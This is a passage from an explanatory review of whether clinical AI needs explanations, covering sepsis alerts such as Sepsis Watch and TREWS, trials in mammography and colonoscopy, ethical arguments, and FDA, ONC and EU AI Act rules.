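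3. The physician reviews the patient. Nobody moves to the treatment list until the physician has confirmed that treatment is needed.
4. The nurse then tracks whether the patient gets antibiotics and tests on time.

On an average day, about 14 patients met the criteria and another seven were at high risk, or roughly one call every 70 minutes. The team had set the threshold with one nurse's workload in mind and agreed on a ceiling of four high-risk alerts an hour. When calls to the nurse in charge of intake didn't reliably lead to treatment, the team had the rapid response nurse phone the patient's own nurse instead.

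Sendak and colleagues found that good test results were not enough to build trust. Managers responded to statistics, while doctors and nurses responded to individual cases. In the month before Sepsis Watch launched on 5 November 2018, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between the rapid response nurses and the emergency physicians, who had rarely worked together. The team called the system a tool and never used the term "artificial intelligence". The whole project took about 8,000 staff hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person, not counting students and trainees.

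Some explanation might still have been useful. Like Epic's first model, Sepsis Watch used signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as orders for antibiotics and lactate tests, because these made its predictions more accurate. The physician would often realize during the phone call that the alert was based on these signs, since she would know what she had ordered, but the call would take up her time to tell her something she already knew.

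It is uncertain whether patients did better. Sendak and colleagues gave no outcome data but planned a before-and-after comparison. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation has since said that Duke doubled its compliance with the three-hour set of sepsis treatments that it reports to Medicare. In Sendak and colleagues' paper, 51% of emergency patients with sepsis already received the three main items in time before the launch. Doubling that would exceed 100%, so the institute must be using a different measure. Even if the improvement is real, Duke introduced the network together with the calls, the training and weekly performance reports, so no one can say how much each contributed.

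Duke extended the system to the emergency departments of its two community hospitals in June 2019. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* describes a later test of the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The test evaluated the model's predictions, but a hospital that installed the model without the nurses might get quite different results.

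### TREWS and the starred measurements

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), from Johns Hopkins University, showed clinicians reasons for its alerts. The alert page listed the patient's measurements and starred the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaced each value with the population average, recalculated the risk, and ranked the values by the size of the change. The stars accurately showed which values most influenced the model by this measure. But because the ranking ignored direction, a value that had lowered the risk could also get a star.

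Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months. The clinicians had little time to explore features such as the stars. None fully understood the model, and some believed it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. They didn't think understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. They valued experience with the system, colleagues' recommendations and evidence that it worked on patients like theirs.

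Clinicians also wanted to see the patient for themselves. At their request, TREWS held back each alert until there was a sign of organ dysfunction that they could verify at the bedside. The delay meant losing some early warning. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, except that clinicians could check the alert by examining the patient instead of the explanation.

The interviews come from one hospital and excluded people who had stopped using TREWS. Suchi Saria, one of the authors, founded Bayesian Health, which now sells the system. But records from five hospitals show that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts over two years, compared with the 6% to 45% that Henry and colleagues cite as typical for alert systems. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Since they made these judgements after seeing the alert, the 38% isn't an independent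 measure of its accuracy.

### Prompt responses and deaths

The best-known result for TREWS concerns 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when no one confirmed it in that time. All these patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt with slow responses and does not directly compare hospitals with and without TREWS. Cleveland Clinic (2025), which has invested in Bayesian Health, makes the stronger claim in a press release that the system's performance and high adoption "led to" an 18% reduction in mortality.

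Patients with prompt and slow responses may differ in other ways. Suppose that 1,000 patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and another 1,000 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the first group's alerts and 50% of the second's, and the speed of the response has no effect on anyone's survival:

| | Typical symptoms | Confusing symptoms | Deaths | Mortality |
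|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt confirmation | 800 patients | 500 patients | 180 | 13.8% |
| Slow or none | 200 patients | 500 patients | 120 | 17.1% |

Mortality is 19% lower with prompt confirmation, about the same as the published difference, even though promptness saved nobody.

The TREWS team adjusted for how ill patients were and how they presented, and co-author Roy Adams told Freethink that they had tried to control for as many factors as possible. They could adjust only for recorded factors. Freethink's example of a missing factor is a care team too small or too busy to respond, which could harm patients with or without an alert. Conversely, if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients, the comparison will understate the benefit.

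This kind of confounding does occur in sepsis care. *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* examined 590 patients. Those who received Medicare's full set of recommended treatments on time were less likely to die. But patients with complicating features such as confusion, several other illnesses or no fever were less likely to receive the full set, and the link with survival disappeared after adjustment for these and other characteristics. The TREWS result might not disappear in the same way, because the team had already adjusted for some differences of this kind.

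TREWS has since spread. By September 2025, Cleveland Clinic was using Bayesian Health's software at 13 hospitals. At one of them, the clinic reports ten times fewer false alerts and 46% more identified cases than with older rule-based tools. The FDA cleared the company's sepsis device on 30 April 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* explains that the agency therefore considers it substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare had approved an additional payment for hospitals that use it. Saria, the company's founder, told Healthcare Brew that the product will "transparently summarize why this patient was caught". The company is presenting the explanation as a selling point, although the clinicians in Saria's own study had made little use of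 one.

### Other tests of sepsis alerts

The evidence for COMPOSER, the San Diego network with the "top reasons", is stronger in one respect because it compares periods with and without the system. Boussina and colleagues found that in-hospital mortality among sepsis patients was 1.9 percentage points lower after the system was introduced, and the share of patients who received the recommended treatments was 5.0 points higher. Patients received antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55% of cases where the nurse reported telling a doctor. The alert could plausibly save lives this way, but nurses may also have escalated the clearest cases, which doctors would have treated quickly anyway. Other changes in care between the two periods could also have contributed to the improvements.

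Randomised evidence is rarer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies examined a model's effects on care, not just its accuracy, and one of those was a randomised trial. In that trial, at a single centre in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour with a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster antibiotics don't guarantee fewer deaths. The trial also couldn't show whether explaining the alert made any difference, because it compared the alert with standard care.

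### The Swedish mammography trial

In MASAI, the randomised Swedish trial mentioned earlier, two radiologists read each mammogram in the standard group. In the AI group, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. The marks showed radiologists where to look but not how the model had reached its score.

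Gommers and colleagues published the final results in January 2026. Sánchez gives them alongside the trial's earlier reports:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 44%. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matter because some are tumours that screening missed. There were 12% fewer with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48).

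Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. It rises when screening finds more cancers, even if the same number turn up later. If the interval rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have reached 78%. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, which would make finding them overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

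The trial is nonetheless strong evidence that radiologists can find more cancers with less work and no increase in false alarms, without knowing why the model flagged an image. As in the aneurysm study, the marks gave them something to inspect. The trial can't show whether the marks, the risk score or the different division of labour produced the benefit, or whether giving radiologists the model's reasons would have increased it.

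A system may need even less explanation if no clinician has to interpret its findings. The case for using such a system rests on its measured accuracy. Sánchez describes a trial of software that diagnosed eye disease with no specialist checking its results at the point of care. In 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

### Colonoscopy after a period with AI

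During a colonoscopy, detection software can point out possible growths on the live video. Some growths are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a colonoscopy's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez reports two randomised trials in which the software raised this rate, from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. In the first trial, the gain was mainly in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed or died of cancer.

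A 2025 study measured how often doctors detected adenomas in procedures without AI, before and after they became used to AI detection software. They detected adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards, a relative drop of about a fifth.

This before-and-after study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so several explanations remain possible. The most obvious is that the doctors had lost some skill or had got into the habit of waiting for the software to point things out. One TREWS user had a similar worry, that many colleagues would "quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do". The later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez classes this result, like those of the simulated reading experiments, as a signal that needs further testing.

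Even if the whole fall is real, using the software could still be worthwhile. If detection rises by 9 to 14 points when the software is on, as in the two trials, and falls by six points when it is off, doctors who use it in more than about 30% to 40% of their procedures will still find adenomas in more patients overall. Patients lose out when their doctor has to work without it, for example during a breakdown or after the doctor moves to another hospital.

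### Language models and open-ended diagnosis

Sánchez's review includes only one randomised trial of language models for open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to work out what is wrong from a whole case, and that trial used written cases instead of real patients. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians with access could read the model's reasoning, question it and ask for alternatives, but they still gained almost nothing from a tool that was much better at the task than they were.

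The result could be better on a ward, because a doctor can examine the patient to test the model's suggestion. It could also be worse, because she has to decide what to type in, and the model's output can't reflect a symptom she leaves out.

### Randomising the explanation

None of these field studies randomly assigned which clinicians would see an explanation. The randomised trials compared care with and without AI, and in the observational studies explanations were either built into the system or absent. Comparing TREWS, which had stars, with Sepsis Watch, whose designers gave interpretability low priority, wouldn't isolate the effect of explanations, because the two also differ in their models, patients, staffing and procedures.

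The benefit of explanations is hard to detect in clinical trials partly because it is likely to be small. In Haag's analysis of experiments, adding an explanation to advice had about a sixth of the effect of giving advice and explanation together. If the same ratio held for the Thai trial's gain of about eight percentage points in prompt antibiotic treatment, an explanation would account for roughly 1.4 points. A trial would need about 18,000 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if it randomised whole wards.

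A trial of what clinicians do with alerts would be easier. Software can show the stars with a random half of alerts and omit them from the rest. With about 28,000 evaluated alerts, as many as TREWS had over two years, such a trial could detect a change of less than two percentage points in how often clinicians confirm sepsis. To tell whether the change was an improvement, the hospital would also need reviewers to determine which patients had sepsis, without knowing what the alert had shown.

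## Ethical and legal arguments about requiring explanations in medicine

Experiments can measure how explanations change decisions, but there could be other reasons to require explanations. For instance, doctors might owe patients an explanation even when it doesn't change the decision. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) lists the usual reasons, including better decisions, autonomy, detecting bias, trust and liability. She describes an unresolved dispute between two camps and attributes it partly to a lack of data.

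### Answering for a decision

The main argument for a requirement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A clinician answers for her decisions about a patient.
2. To answer for a decision, she must be able to give reasons for it.
3. Advice from an opaque model gives her no reasons.
4. Therefore, advice from an opaque model should not guide care.

Few people dispute that clinicians are accountable for their decisions, but accountability could require two kinds of explanation. A doctor who gave antibiotics on a model's advice could explain why she thought the patient had an infection, or how the model calculated its score. Ordinary practice requires only the first. A doctor who acts on a blood test doesn't need to know the chemistry, but she should know how often the test is right and whether anything about this patient could make it wrong. Advice from a model of known accuracy is evidence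 in the same way, even if she doesn't know how the model produced it.

Hildt makes the stronger point that a black box leaves its users only the choice of whether to rely on it. Suppose a doctor knows that a high potassium result came from a damaged blood sample. She can ignore the result herself, but she can't remove it from a score that was calculated with it. To do that, she would need to see the model's inputs and rerun it without the bad one, which requires much less than a full explanation of the model.

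The argument is also a problem for supporters of post hoc explanations. If a doctor must give the model's actual reasons, the doctor needs a readable model, as Rudin holds, because a post hoc attribution may misrepresent those reasons. According to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, Babic and colleagues likewise point out that the black box still makes the decision when a post hoc explanation is added.

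*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can improve users' working understanding of a system, make clinicians and AI more accurate together, and help clinicians justify their decisions. The claim about accuracy is empirical, and the average gain in Haag's analysis was very small. The claim about justification is probably true, but explanations can also help clinicians justify wrong decisions. GPT-4V, for example, wrote equally fluent reasons for right and wrong diagnoses of moles.

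### Tested reliability instead of reasons

Opponents of requiring explanations reply that medicine has never depended on knowing how treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Experienced clinicians also make judgements they can't fully explain afterwards.

Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. On this view, a hospital should ask whether a model has performed well on the exact task it will do, preferably in a trial against usual care, and should keep checking once the model is in use. It should not choose a less accurate model because it is simpler, since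 more patients would die.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, add that current explanations of single predictions give false reassurance. Clinicians tend to assume that a highlighted region contains the feature they would have looked for. Ghassemi et al. want hospitals to rely on thorough validation, and they see explanations mainly as a tool for developers and auditors. This fits the evidence well, since heat maps helped researchers find the shortcuts in COVID-19 detectors but barely helped clinicians who were using a biased model.

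Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, argue that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if no one can see inside it. Signs of reliability include testing, stable results when conditions change, and a record of past successes and failures. But Durán and Jongsma don't think a justified belief settles what to do. A doctor may be right to believe a model's prognosis and still have to work out with the patient whether treatment is worthwhile.

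### The patient who is an exception

The most serious problem with this view is that reliability is an average, so a model can be reliable overall but much less reliable for some patients. Suppose a model is right for 9,000 of 10,000 patients, or 90%. Of these 10,000 patients, 500 take beta-blockers, and the model is right for only 300 of them because the drug hides a fast pulse. Its accuracy is then 60% for patients on beta-blockers and about 92% for the rest.

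A hospital can test the model separately on patients who take beta-blockers, but only if somebody thinks to do so and there are enough such patients. Testing cannot cover every combination of patient characteristics.

An explanation might help here. If the alert page listed a normal pulse as a reason for the low score, a doctor who knew about the beta-blocker might discount it. But the model may already account for the drug, and the attributions might not show this. She would learn more by rerunning the model with the pulse or the drug changed. A warning that the patient differs from the training cases, like the one COMPOSER gives, also addresses the problem more directly than a list of reasons.

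Another objection is that a reliable system does no good if nobody acts on its advice. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, by Hatherley and colleagues, responds to the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". It argues that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems. For example, suppose an opaque model catches 80 of 100 sepsis cases and an interpretable one catches 70. If staff act on 50% of the opaque model's correct alerts and 70% of the interpretable model's, the opaque model leads to treatment for 40 patients and the interpretable one for 49.

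Hildt describes a trial in which staff do seem to have ignored good advice. In Copenhagen, a neural network listened to emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a likely cardiac arrest. In recorded calls, it had found more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. But when the researchers randomised live calls, dispatchers with the alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those without. The alerts came without reasons, and Hildt thinks this may have contributed, along with false alarms and poor training. No study has tested any of these causes. Duke's experience with Sepsis Watch and the high response rate to TREWS suggest that training, workflow and a good record can persuade staff to accept a system even if they pay little attention to explanations.

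Blackman's review of the arguments on both sides finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations. The distinction makes sense if a clinician is there to take responsibility and catch mistakes. But people using AI often miss its mistakes, and an autonomous system can at least be tested in exactly the form patients will encounter. The eye-disease software that Sánchez describes was tested this way.

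### Informed consent

Patients have a right to decide about their own treatment, and they need relevant information to do so. Some argue that a patient can't give informed consent to an operation if the doctor can't explain why the software recommended it.

Requiring doctors to explain to patients how the software works would hold them to a higher standard than they meet for other treatments. Someone who agrees to take lithium needs to know the likely benefits, the risks and the alternatives, but not how the drug acts on the brain. By analogy, a patient would need to know how often the software is right about people like her, and what her doctor thinks.

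Some facts about a model still matter for consent. If software ranks cancer treatments by expected survival, a patient who cares more about staying out of hospital should know that the ranking doesn't account for time in hospital. Her doctor can tell her in a sentence that the software was built to maximise survival, without explaining how it scored her case.

A post hoc explanation could leave a patient less well informed. Hildt discusses a study of three neural networks used to detect signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. All three had an accuracy above 82%, but the explanation method LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each. If a doctor told a patient which region had led to her result, that explanation would depend on the choice of network as well as on her brain.

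### Detecting bias

Explanations also sometimes reveal that a model treats some patients unfairly, but bias is usually a difference between groups, and a clinician sees one patient at a time. If a model misses 10% of cancers in one group and 20% in another, each explanation may look reasonable. An auditor can find the difference by comparing error rates between the groups. A low attribution for race or sex does not rule out bias either, because correlated inputs can carry the same information.

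Supporters of explanations often cite a pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. Critics respond that the model correctly predicted who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who could safely go home. A clear statement of what the model predicts should have ruled out that use. But the statement would not have identified the patients at risk, whereas people readily found the asthma term by reading an interpretable model.

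### The US rule on independent review

In US law, decision support avoids regulation as a medical device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision instead of replacing or directing it.
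- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The FDA revised its guidance on these criteria on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, though the criteria are law.

Explanations can't exempt most of the systems that researchers have tested on clinicians from the FDA's device rules. Software that analyses X-rays or skin photographs is a device however good its explanations are, and so is a sepsis alert. The FDA considers that professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that time pressure makes automation bias worse. This agrees with what TREWS users told interviewers. Covington points out that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical", but it has given examples.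 The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules on certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it does if the software predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

For less urgent advice, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the inputs, the general method, the data it is based on and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the software show relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data. Little of this is feature attribution, and none of it requires a complete account of the model.

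Two of the FDA's examples show how much the criterion can cover. In one, software suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease and shows how the patient's details match the criteria in a named guideline. A doctor can check each step, so this is the kind of explanation Fok and Weld expect to help. In the other, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the criterion because, among other things, it doesn't adequately disclose its inputs or show which variables most influenced the recommendation. Adding a list of those variables would remove one objection, but a doctor still couldn't use the list to check whether the recommendation was right.

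The criterion requires that the software be intended to let clinicians review the reasons for its advice. The FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't ask them to show that clinicians reject more wrong advice. Software that meets all four criteria avoids the FDA's review of devices. Under the law, then, a chance to review the reasons can replace an outside check on safety and performance, but experiments give little support for this substitution unless the reasons are easy to verify.

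### Model cards in US health records

A separate US rule covers predictive tools in certified health-record software. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 facts about each tool, together called a model card. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) lists some of them, including the tool's intended use, target patients, known risks, training data and external validation method.

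The model card requirement is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the final rule removes only 14 but still abolishes the model cards. The rule generally takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US government's audit office.

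Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the dispute. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments on the issue opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers are the hospital staff who buy and oversee software.

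The commenters have a good point. With a proper account of the training data and validation, a purchasing committee could have asked how the developers of Epic's first model had defined sepsis, which a nurse could not have learned from a list of top reasons. But developers write the cards themselves, and Epic's own accuracy figures were too high. A card gives a hospital claims about the model, which the hospital still has to check against its own patients.

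Federal policy still addresses the subject, because the FDA's guidance recommends that developers provide much of the same information if they want their software to stay outside device regulation. But a recommendation is weaker than a condition of certification. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to record how often staff overrule the software. It gives the example of a Medicare pilot in which AI screens coverage requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Reviewers therefore reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals, which nobody could have discovered from the explanation of a single case.

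### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs assessment by an independent body. The Act also lists high-risk uses outside product law, including the triage of emergency patients. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, including medical devices.

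Three of the Act's provisions bear on explanations:

| Provision | What it requires | Can explanations deliver it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency (Article 13) | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Partly; clear instructions and accuracy figures may do more |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output | Not on present evidence |
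| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | People affected by certain decisions can learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, since this doesn't require the model's full reasoning |

The transparency article doesn't require post hoc explanations, and a hospital could meet most of its requirements with a good manual. The instructions for a system must cover its accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, describe features that explain its output.

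The oversight article is unusual in naming automation bias, but being aware of the bias is a weak defence against it. Planted errors still misled the physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. Explanations often make people more likely to accept wrong advice, so a developer who added one to satisfy this article could make the problem worse. Asking clinicians for their own answer before showing them the AI's has better support, despite its trade-offs.

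The right to an explanation applies only to the listed uses, although it sounds the most demanding. A patient whom software placed low in an emergency queue might be able to invoke it, but a patient whose tumour an AI medical device missed generally couldn't, unless the device also fell under a listed use. Where the right applies, a hospital can report the software's score, how staff interpreted it and what else they considered, even if nobody can explain how the network calculated the score.

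### Liability for following or rejecting advice

Courts generally judge negligence by whether a doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. A doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI can therefore still be negligent, and one who rejects correct advice is not necessarily so. The standard depends largely on normal practice. As long as normal practice doesn't include AI, a doctor is legally safest if she follows the AI's advice only when it matches what she would have done anyway. Yet the AI can improve her decision only when its advice differs from her own judgment. If a validated system becomes part of normal care, ignoring its alerts will become harder to defend.

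An explanation can help either side in court. If an alert listed an antibiotic order as its main reason, a doctor could cite this to defend dismissing the alert. If she had followed the alert and harmed the patient, the patient's lawyer could argue that she should have doubted it for the same reason. An unfaithful explanation might mislead the court as well as the doctor.

Holding clinicians responsible for a model's advice doesn't enable them to check it. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for overlooking a symptom in front of her, or for ignoring a warning that data were missing. But she can't discover at the bedside that a vendor defined sepsis badly or that the model performs poorly at her hospital. The vendor and the hospital can find such faults much more easily, so there is a strong case for holding them responsible.

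The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product is defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. A patient harmed by an opaque system may therefore be able to win compensation without anyone explaining how the model reached its output.
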